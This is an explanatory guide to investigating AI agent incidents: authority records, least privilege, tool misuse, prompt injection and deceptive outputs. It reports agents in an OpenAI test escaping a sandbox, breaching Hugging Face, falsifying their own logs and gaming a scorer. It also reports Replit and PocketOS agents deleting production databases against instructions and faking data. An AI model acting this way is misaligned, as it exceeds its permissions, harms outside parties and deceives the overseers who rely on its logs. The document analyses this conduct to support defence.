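1. Write down the observed action in neutral words, preferably from a log that the agent can't edit: "At 15:10 the agent used a website form to ask the manufacturer for failure rates." Words such as "leaked" or "tried to" assume the answer.
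2. Find the authority in force at that moment. At 15:10, contact with outsiders needed the buying manager's written approval. If she approved it at 16:00, her approval covers later messages but not this one.
3. Look for the source of the instruction in everything the agent had read by then. It might be the operator, another employee, an attacker, another agent or nobody.
4. Give a verdict of authorised, unauthorised or scope unclear.

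An instruction makes an action authorised only if the person who gave it had the power to approve that action. If an attacker prompted the action, it is still unauthorised, and the team also has to deal with the attack. The team can also use the source of the instruction to determine whether the action was "uninstructed" in the US agencies' sense.

| Observed action | Authority in force | Source of the instruction | Verdict |
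|---|---|---|---|
| Read 900 return notes | Permitted method | Buying manager | Authorised |
| Wrote to the manufacturer | Forbidden without written approval | None found | Unauthorised |
| Logged in to a trade association's site with a password from a web page | Forbidden, because the retailer did not issue the password | Hidden text on the page | Unauthorised, and an attack |
| Registered a free account to read a public forum about coffee machines | Public web pages permitted, no rule on registering accounts | None found | Scope unclear |

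"Scope unclear" is for actions that no rule covers or that two rules treat differently. Without this verdict, responders have to stretch the wording of the record to reach a yes or a no. The verdict should have consequences, or responders will use it to avoid deciding difficult cases. The retailer could stop the agent from registering more accounts, give the buying manager one working day to decide, and add her decision to the record. The first registration remains "scope unclear" because the new rule did not exist at the time. If many of an agent's actions receive this verdict, its record is too vague.

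### The task and the limits in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the AI evaluation organisation METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text.

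The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a target program with a specified vulnerability and had to use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. According to METR, the instructions made clear that the agent should use only the specified vulnerability and would fail if it used another approach. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it had designed to keep agents off the internet. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

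Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 (22%). Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed after finding a way to talk to one another came from this group.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a shared store of software packages as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

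| Limit | What agents did | Did the controls allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Work separately from other agents | Left one another messages in the package store | Yes, with ordinary permissions |
| Use only the specified vulnerability | Worked out the flags by another route | Yes, because OpenAI had no check for this |
| Stay off the internet | Used flaws in the package store to get out | No |
| Attack only the assigned target | Used exposed credentials and security flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems | No |
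| Leave the activity log accurate | Made some logs show commands that had not run | No |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle users' datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents' use of the message board was outside their task, although the controls allowed it. OpenAI traces the first version of the board to training runs in May, two months before the attack. OpenAI had given agents a shared credential for fetching software packages, which they used to leave notes without exploiting any flaw. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked for a file that was missing from its task. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. An operator that dismisses harmless-looking actions may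 miss early signs of more serious behaviour.

The source of the instructions is less obvious. OpenAI had assigned the ExploitGym tasks, but agents that reached the board also received requests and assignments from other agents. METR thinks they may have taken those messages as instructions, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the models to collaborate in some settings. The other agents had no authority to expand the task, so the attack was unauthorised whichever agent proposed it. For this reason, the sample record for the retailer rules out approval by other agents.

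### How the two companies traced the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. On 4 July heavy traffic from agents knocked the store offline, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed that route and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents had a new message board running the next day.

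Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It adds that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board, or of what the communication meant, when they dealt with the July outage. If a written rule had banned contact between agents, the on-call staff would have known on 27 June, before the agents had harmed anyone outside OpenAI, that the contact was a breach. They might still have let the test continue, but only by approving a known breach of its limits.

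Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but did not know which model was behind it. By the time Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported the incident to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data.

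The investigation that found the connection began on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, with a seemingly unrelated alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also seen the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account during its investigation. Each company had only part of the evidence until they compared records. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

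OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed, which examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

### What the investigators concluded about motive

The agents' reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts, suggests that they knew they were cheating. METR had access to this reasoning and found that agents often described the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR looked for this awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, but found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. Early coverage had suggested that the agents may not have understood that they were cheating, including Fortune (2026) in late July, after Hugging Face published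 its technical account. Adrien Carreira, who helped write that account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

This awareness rarely stopped the agents. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another that avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which one tried to do so.

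OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, a form of reward hacking. METR concludes that most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make an impossible task look solved. METR used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The tools found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' past attempts in 89. They classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or past attempts for about 30%.

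METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and it considers the two motives hard to separate. METR's explanation still fits the evidence better, because many of the agents already believed their task had no solution to steal. They also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

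Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent", but he was talking about OpenAI, according to The Record. An incident report should record the company's intent separately from the agents' apparent aim, because the company's intent may affect its legal liability, while the agents' aim helps responders predict what they might try next and decide what to repair. Neither determines whether the agents' actions were unauthorised.

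### Whether the limits were obvious only afterwards

Any definition that covers implicit limits can be criticised for relying on hindsight. People may praise an agent's clever shortcut if it works, but report the same conduct as an incident if it causes damage. OpenAI partly concedes this point, saying that finding hidden efficiencies can be exactly what a developer wants from an intelligent agent, which makes the boundary hard to draw during training.

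The reply is that operators can decide many borderline cases in advance. The retailer could add a short list to the research agent's record:

- reading a public forum is fine;
- registering an account needs approval;
- asking the owner of a private dataset for access needs approval;
- using a login that somebody left on a public page is never allowed;
- exchanging messages with other agents is never allowed, except through a tool that the retailer provides for it.

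The reply works only if someone could have written the relevant rules before the event. That was possible for the attack on Hugging Face, because a ban on using other people's credentials is ordinary security practice. The agents also recognised during the attack that it was out of scope. The message board is a harder case, because few people would have thought to ban notes in a package store. But OpenAI already had an official tool for communication between agents, so it could have banned all other channels, which would have covered the notes.

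Some cases would remain unclear. On 10 July, agents asked for access to private datasets on Hugging Face, and a few received it. In ExploitGym this was plainly outside the task, because the agents should not have been on the internet. But a human researcher would make the same request without hesitation, so if an operator had given an agent internet access and written no rule about such requests, "scope unclear" would be the fair verdict.

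Advance rules therefore answer most of the objection. An operator can reduce the remaining bias by having someone judge the action from the log entry and the version of the record in force at the time, before learning what damage the action did. Hindsight is also a bigger problem for assigning blame than for stopping harm, because a team can halt an agent while the verdict is still unclear and without deciding that anyone was at fault.

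### Checking an agent's account of its reasons

An agent's reasoning is often the best evidence of why it acted, and METR could say little about motive without it. Investigators still need to check that reasoning, because it is the agent's own account. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar recommends keeping records where the agent can't access them and relying on logs created by the systems that receive the agent's requests.

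METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of the July transcripts, about 7%, that agents had falsified records of their own tool calls, so that the log showed one command while another ran. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR says the transcripts it received did contain altered outputs. The two may be describing different logs, but it is safer to plan for the possibility that an agent can alter its own logs. Agents also mislabelled their work. One submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary diagnostics.

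Using another AI model to read the transcripts does not remove the problem. METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol because it had too much material to read by hand, and it found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. The analysis agent that reported on the false diagnostics did not make clear that the conduct was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

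Investigators may not be able to question the agent afterwards. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so METR could not question it or run it again. If an operator can question the model, it will generate a new answer, which may give a plausible reason rather than the real one. The Decoder lists what METR would want to learn from a full investigation, including whether the agent took steps to deceive people and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. Only experiments could answer the last question with any confidence, and METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

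A retailer investigating one message to a manufacturer can simply record the agent's stated reason, the evidence for it and what is still unknown. Suppose the research agent's stated reason was that the manufacturer would have the best figures on failures. The website's confirmation page shows that the message asked only for failure rates, which is consistent with that reason. If nothing in the logs explains why the agent did not ask the buying manager first, the team should record that part of the cause as "unknown".

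## Overly permissive access and misuse of connected tools

The research agent could write to the manufacturer only because its web tool could submit forms as well as read pages. The retailer enabled form submission when it set up the agent, although the agent's task never required it, and nothing went wrong until 15:10 on 17 November.

Overly permissive access can last for months without harming anyone. The team still has to remove it, but the job can often wait a few days. Tool misuse is a specific act, with a time, a target and usually a log entry. It is more urgent because it may still be going on when the team hears about it.

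### When excess access is a hazard, a near-miss or an incident

Excess access is too common to treat as an emergency. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a security vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in which 99.8% had more access than they needed. Neither figure is specific to agents, but agents run on the same accounts and access controls.

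An operator can log excess access according to what has happened to it so far:

- It is a hazard if the access exists and the logs contain no attempt to use it.
- It is a near-miss if some event brought it close to causing harm. The agent might try to submit a form and meet a filter, or its key might sit on a public page for an hour without anyone using it.
- It is an incident if the agent, or anyone else, used the access for something outside the task.

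Before calling overly permissive access a hazard, the engineer who finds it should check the logs back to the day the access began. If the logs do not go back that far, the engineer should record "use unknown", because "unused" would be a guess.

If the retailer's security policy allows agents only the access they need, every permission they don't need can count as an incident under the US statute. The retailer could limit the rule to permissions to change live systems or access customers' data, and assign unused access the lowest severity rating.

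### Measuring excess access

Excess access is the set of permissions an agent has been granted but does not need. *SkillScope* (2026) determines which permissions are needed using Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires. It applies the principle to each task separately, since an action that one task needs may be excessive for another.

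The list of permissions granted is longer than most operators expect. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as every operation, on every resource, that it can cause the system to perform, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. That includes access the operator never deliberately gave it:

- from users, because an agent that acts for the finance director can open whatever she can open;
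- from shared accounts, because a refund agent that logs in through the stock program's account can also change stock levels;
- from other agents, because an agent with no payment tool can still cause payments if a billing agent acts on its requests;
- from stray credentials, because an agent that can read a folder can use any key somebody left in it.

The access an agent needs can also depend on who is asking. *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026) describes a hypothetical intern who tells a company's internal agent that he sits on the board and asks about acquisition targets. The agent has access to live company databases, so it answers. A real director might be entitled to that answer, but the agent has more access than it needs when it is working for an intern.

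Suppose the refund agent's token allows 40 operations. The retailer looks at 90 days of logs and finds that the agent used six of them. The agent also needs a seventh, to export the year's refunds for the tax return every January.

| Operations the token allows | Number | Used in 90 days? | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders, payments and return notes; issue refunds; add notes; reply to customers | 6 | Yes | Yes |
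| Export the year's refunds | 1 | No | Yes |
| Other reading, such as staff rotas | 24 | No | No |
| Other changes, such as editing prices | 7 | No | No |
| Administration, such as creating accounts | 2 | No | No |

The token allows 40 operations, 33 more than the agent needs. If an engineer keeps only the operations that appear in the logs, they will remove 34, including one required for the January export. The export will fail, and somebody with a tax deadline may then restore the old token with all 40 operations.

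A 90-day window of logs has about a one in four chance of including a yearly job. A full year of logs would catch the export but could still miss something rarer, such as restoring the order system after a failure. The engineer therefore has to ask the agent's owner what the task involves over a year. The retailer could then keep the agent's access to the six everyday operations and grant the export for one week each January.

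Logs can also make an unnecessary permission look necessary, because an agent may use it without needing it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents built on many mainstream models choose more powerful tools than they need. The experiments were simulations in which a weaker tool was always enough, so they don't show how often this happens in real workplaces. Parkinson and colleagues report that in tests of this kind, across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time.

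An agent can choose a more powerful tool than its task needs without any attacker being involved. *FORTIS* (2026) identifies three reasons. Models prefer tools that require fewer details, they use a tool that covers many records when they could use a narrower one several times, and they treat a missing optional feature as permission to use a stronger tool that has it. If the refund agent corrects two customers' addresses with a tool that can edit the whole customer list, that tool will appear in the log, and an engineer who removes only the tools missing from the log will keep it.

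A plain count also treats every permission as equally dangerous. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The refund agent's excess of 24 read, 7 write and 2 administration permissions then scores 24 + 21 + 18 = 63. The nine write and administration permissions are 27% of the excess by number but 62% by weight, so the retailer should remove them first. The weights are a policy choice, and Parkinson and colleagues do not offer them as estimates of loss. Permission to read private data scores only 1, so an operator has to mark sensitive data separately.

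### Five forms of tool misuse

Removing excess permissions does not prevent an agent from misusing the ones it needs. A refund agent, for example, needs permission to issue refunds and can still issue incorrect ones.

| Form | What the refund agent does | A check that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Refunds order 10482 instead of 10428 | Match the order to the customer who wrote in |
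| Wrong parameters | Refunds $290 on a $250 machine, just under the review threshold | Cap the refund at the price paid |
| Harmful combination | Reads order histories, then emails them to an outsider | Block outside email once the agent has read private records |
| Runaway repetition | Repeats a $250 refund after each time-out and pays it 12 times | Have the payment system reject a second refund on one order |
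| Call induced by prompt injection | Follows a command hidden in a customer's email | Let the agent reply only to the customer who wrote in |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which an operator can apply least privilege: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the call (such as the recipient or the amount), how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. A retailer that controls only which tools its agent can see will miss a call with the wrong order number or amount.

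Harmful combinations of tool calls are easy to overlook because each call looks normal. Parkinson and colleagues discuss a well-known example, the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker who controls the untrusted content can tell the agent to read the private data and send it out. One remedy is a rule that an agent may have at most two of the three in a single session.

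Splitting the work among several agents does not necessarily reduce the risk. One agent might read customers' emails, another might look up orders and a third might send messages. If they act on one another's requests, the group can do all three even though no single agent can. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes that organisations analyse how permissions combine across agents before deploying them.

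A small fault can cause an agent to repeat actions uncontrollably. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describes agents that keep replanning and handing unclear subtasks to one another until the extra tool calls strain the system. Limiting the number of calls would interrupt this, but a limit low enough to stop 12 wrong payments could also delay legitimate ones on a busy day. Rejecting a second refund on the same order would target the error more precisely.

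A team should log misuse even if the task succeeds. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) counts a run as over-privileged if the agent went beyond what the task required, even if the final answer is correct. For example, if the refund agent corrects the two addresses using a tool that can edit the whole list, both addresses end up right, but a mistake next time could alter thousands of them.

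### How injected text becomes an instruction

Ordinary software normally keeps commands separate from data. If a customer types "delete all orders" into a comment box, the order system only stores the words. A language model has no such separation. The scaffolding joins the retailer's instructions, the customer's email and the results of earlier tool calls into one text, called the context, and the model produces its next output from all of it.

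Labels in the context mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give the operator's part priority. This makes a model less likely to follow a command in the customer's part, but it does not make it impossible. The email that exposed 200 order histories would have worked like this:

1. The agent opens the email, and the scaffolding copies all of its text into the context. The attacker has made the command invisible to a person, for example with white letters on a white background, but the model receives it like any other sentence.
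2. The model treats the sentence as part of its job. It returns a request for the order histories and then a request to email them.
3. The scaffolding carries out both requests with the agent's key.
4. The order system and the email system check the key, which is genuine.

An attacker can misuse an agent's connected tools without a password by placing commands in a web page, a tool's description, a tool's reply or a note that the agent saved earlier.

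The cyber agencies recommend filters for injected text and a clear ranking of instructions, but say that input controls can only partially mitigate the risks. An operator should therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and limit what it can do when that happens.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack on GitHub users in which somebody placed a malicious instruction in a public repository (a project's store of code). An agent that read it copied material from its user's private repositories and published it. A common type of access token gives such an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can open. Summarising the open issues in one repository needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the attack, even if the agent had tried to follow the instruction.

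Injected text also stays in the context after the operator withdraws the permission the agent used to fetch it. For example, blocking a poisoned web page does not remove a command the agent has already read. Parkinson and colleagues would treat the session as exposed until the operator discards its context.

A person can exploit an agent's access by asking openly. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the insider doesn't. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The system has to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's.

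### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, whose company SaaStr runs events and an online community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to TechTarget, the first serious trouble came on 17 July, when he complained that the agent was covering up faults with invented data. On 18 July he posted that it had deleted his live production database.

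Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was to change anything. SaaStr counts eleven all-caps warnings to the agent. But the freeze existed only as an instruction in the chat, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The agent also had direct access to the live data because, unknown to Lemkin, Replit used one database for both development and production.

The agent ran a database command without waiting for approval. It wrote afterwards that it had "panicked", according to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. SaaStr says the agent had received empty results from database queries. That explanation relies on the agent's own statement, which is weak evidence of the cause.

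SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and could not roll it back. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked after all (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that a rollback covers database changes.

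Some details differ between accounts:

- Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. An article based on an interview with Replit's chief executive, which *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces in part, credits Replit.
- The AI-generated text of OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes permanent data loss. Lemkin's posts contradict this.
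- SaaStr connects the eleven warnings with the freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin giving the same number just after it describes a set of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had made up, so he may have meant those. The fictional records are in any case separate from the deleted ones.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy.

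### PocketOS, April 2026

The PocketOS deletion took place on 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The company's founder published his account about 30 hours later, before he knew whether he would get the data back. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the live system. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its standing rules prohibited destructive commands unless a user requested them.

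The agent found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

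PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Its customers, mostly car rental firms, had no record of the bookings of people who arrived on Saturday morning to collect vehicles. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than Crane's post suggests, although the incident still caused disruption that weekend.

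Crane says Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or one environment, but he concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. His reply only partly answers the complaint, because those limits restrict where a token works, and Crane wanted one that could manage domains but not delete data. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database, but it might have been useless for managing the live site's domains.

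Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, according to which wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite and that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Both could be right, since a customer who cannot see a backup cannot restore it, even if the host has a copy. PocketOS had to respond as though the data was gone.

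When Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. Crane treats this as a confession. The agent's explanation may not be the real cause, but the rest of the evidence fits a deletion aimed at the wrong target. An authority record for the coding agent could have forbidden deletions, but the agent's standing rules already did, and they did not prevent this one. Preventing it required a second safeguard, either in the token or in Railway's system.

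### A register of agents, owners, credentials and tools

A list of every permission PocketOS had assigned to the coding agent would have missed the token, because nobody had given the agent that token. An operator needs a register of the credentials an agent can reach as well as those it is supposed to use.

The cyber agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are actually running, and denying access to any agent or key not listed in it. Saul (2025), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, says in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that AI systems create accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in responders' inventories. If one of them is compromised, responders can't tell what it can access or which part of the business will stop if they revoke it. Saul wants each one to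 have a human owner who understands both the technology and the business.

The retailer's register might contain these entries:

| Agent | Owner | Credential and where it is kept | What it reaches | Tools | What stops if the retailer revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Head of customer service | Refund token, in the company's password vault | Orders, payments, customer email | Look up order, issue refund, send reply | Refunds, within minutes |
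| Research agent | Buying manager | Research key, in the vault, expires 30 November | Public web, copy of returns data, drafts folder | Search, read, calculate | One report |
| None assigned | Head of web services | Old domain token, in a settings file | The whole hosting account | Any command the host accepts | Possibly nothing, but nobody has checked |

The last row is the most worrying, and the retailer would miss it by starting from a list of agents. To find it, somebody has to search the files, shared folders and settings that agents can read. The retailer should revoke the token after checking that nothing depends on it, or at least move it to the vault.

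A register goes out of date as soon as an engineer adds a tool. The retailer could refuse to issue a new key until someone fills in the owner and the expiry date. It could also compare the register with its live accounts each month, which would also reveal agents that employees set up without telling anyone.

### Grading tools by whether their effects can be undone

The agencies advise operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They recommend human approval where errors would have serious consequences, for example before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. The designers or the operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

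Four grades are enough for the retailer:

| Grade | Examples | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Look up an order | Log it, and restrict private data separately |
| The retailer can undo it | Edit a note, delete a record that the system keeps for 48 hours | Allow it, with an alert well before the time limit |
| Undoing it needs somebody else | Pay a refund, place an order with a supplier | Cap the amount and the number, with approval above the cap |
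| Nobody can undo it | Email customers' data to an outsider, erase the only copy of a record | Remove the tool, or require approval every time |

The grade depends on the route the agent uses, because the same action can be reversible by one route and permanent by another. At Railway, a person who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the API, where the same deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

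Delaying permanent deletion helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed at once, but at the retailer, an alert from Saturday went unread until Monday, and the deletion would have become permanent over the weekend. Replit now keeps restore points for production databases for 7 or 28 days, depending on the customer's plan, which gives customers more time to discover a deletion.

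Undoing an action can also erase valid data. If the retailer restores Friday's database on Monday, it loses the weekend's orders unless it has saved them elsewhere. Engineers should test each recovery route before they assign a grade, and record how long it takes and what it overwrites. They should not rely on the agent's output instead of a test, since the Replit agent was wrong about the rollback.

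### What least privilege costs

Narrow permissions block some legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured this effect using 600 invented tasks for a fictional company with six departments. The baseline agent had all 15 available permissions, each weighted by risk. Limiting permissions by department reduced the risk-weighted exposure by 27.9%. Adding a small AI model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed increased the reduction to 84.4%.

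But the model made mistakes in both directions. Of the 100 tasks Noyan kept for testing, 21 lost at least one permission they needed, and in his main comparison 23 still had at least one they did not need. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, left only 11 tasks without a permission they needed but gave unnecessary permissions to 42. The 84.4% figure somewhat overstates the model's performance because it includes permissions removed by mistake. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed while staying accurate about what it granted. None of the settings he tried met both conditions.

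Fixed bans on combinations of permissions did worse. When the predicting model was bypassed, the bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such bans need finer permissions and must apply while the agent is working. For example, the refund agent could still answer customers under a ban on emailing anyone except the customer concerned, but not under a ban on email for any agent that can read customers' orders.

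Users may also undo restrictions that slow them down. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, and expect users to grant broad access so they can get on with their work. After Replit separated its databases, a user in the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync* called the change "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Others suggested pointing the live app at the development database, which would restore the arrangement that had exposed Lemkin's data.

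The cyber agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. On that advice, the retailer probably should not let an agent pay refunds at all. Few firms that already rely on agents will restrict them that much.

The case for least privilege is strongest for permissions that a task never needs. The retailer can remove all 33 of the refund agent's excess operations without blocking any legitimate refund, though finding them takes effort. PocketOS's agent had no need to delete live data, so a token without that permission would not have hindered its work. The trade-off that Noyan measured arises when nobody knows in advance which permissions a task will need.

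For those tasks, an operator can be strict about permanent effects and more relaxed about reading ordinary data. Noyan's most cautious tiered setting similarly requires more confidence to grant a high-risk permission than a low-risk one. Parkinson and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a system in which agents borrow extra permissions for a limited time. Each permission uses part of a budget that refills gradually, and the agent's planning software receives the amount each one uses.

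The retailer also needs to track the problems its restrictions cause. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging restrictions by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop. If the refund agent's new token causes 30 refusals in its first month and 25 of them block legitimate refunds, the token's permissions are too narrow, and the owner should widen them before staff start working around them.

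## Malicious outputs: when what the agent produces does the harm

Even a refund agent with the narrowest possible access permissions has to write to customers. Access controls can limit whom it writes to, but they do not check whether its messages are true. Suppose a customer reports that her coffee machine gave her a small electric shock. The agent replies that an independent laboratory found this model safe, although no laboratory has tested it, and she plugs the machine back in.

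### Judging content by its effect on the recipient

An output that serves to attack, deceive or defraud its recipient is malicious whatever its cause, much as engineers call a program malicious regardless of its author's intent. To apply this definition, a responder asks what would happen to someone who believed the content. Here, a customer would keep using a machine that might injure her.

Responders who need proof of intent before acting may wait indefinitely. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its July 2026 incident, it could not yet tell when its agents had understood that they were dealing with real people. The law may not provide a workable test either. Knowingly giving police a false report is an offence in Pennsylvania, but the statute refers to "a person", as Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out.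 Meanwhile, the output can keep causing harm. Malware that a Claude model uploaded during Anthropic's tests ran on 15 systems before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). Engineers can study the agent's apparent aim after the recipients have been warned.

### Honest errors, biased outputs and permitted tests

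A definition based on effect could make every mistake a malicious output, since a wrong delivery date also misleads the customer who reads it. The retailer can narrow the definition to content that presents an invented person, test or document as real, or that hides what it will do to the recipient. A wrong delivery date meets neither condition, so it is an honest error, but the invented laboratory test meets the first. Some of the inventions that engineers call hallucinations will therefore count as malicious outputs, which is reasonable if the recipient might act on them and be harmed.

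A 2025 court filing is a borderline case. Anthropic's lawyers asked Claude to format a citation for a statistics article, and it gave the right link, year and publication but a made-up title and false authors. The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team* reports that the company called this an "honest citation mistake". That seems fair, because the article exists, a judge could have found it through the link, and, according to Anthropic, it supports the testimony that cited it. If the article had not existed, the citation would have been false evidence.

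Biased output treats some people worse than others without good reason. Suppose the refund agent asks for a receipt only from customers who write in imperfect English. If the retailer requires receipts, each request is accurate, and the bias shows only when someone compares hundreds of replies. If the retailer has no such rule, the agent is also giving those customers a false reason to give up their money, so the messages are both biased and malicious.

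Security staff sometimes send fake scam emails to see who falls for them. The retailer might let an agent do this to its own employees, and the agent might also email a driver who works for a delivery firm. Although the emails to employees are permitted, the one to the driver is a malicious output because neither he nor his employer agreed to the test.

### Sorting outputs by the response they need

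The five kinds of output below need different first steps, so a responder should identify the kind before looking for the cause.

| Output | Example at the retailer | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code or packages | A stock-checking script that also copies passwords | Take it down, and tell everyone who downloaded it to disconnect the affected machines |
| Deceptive messages | The claim about the laboratory test | Stop sending, and warn recipients by another route |
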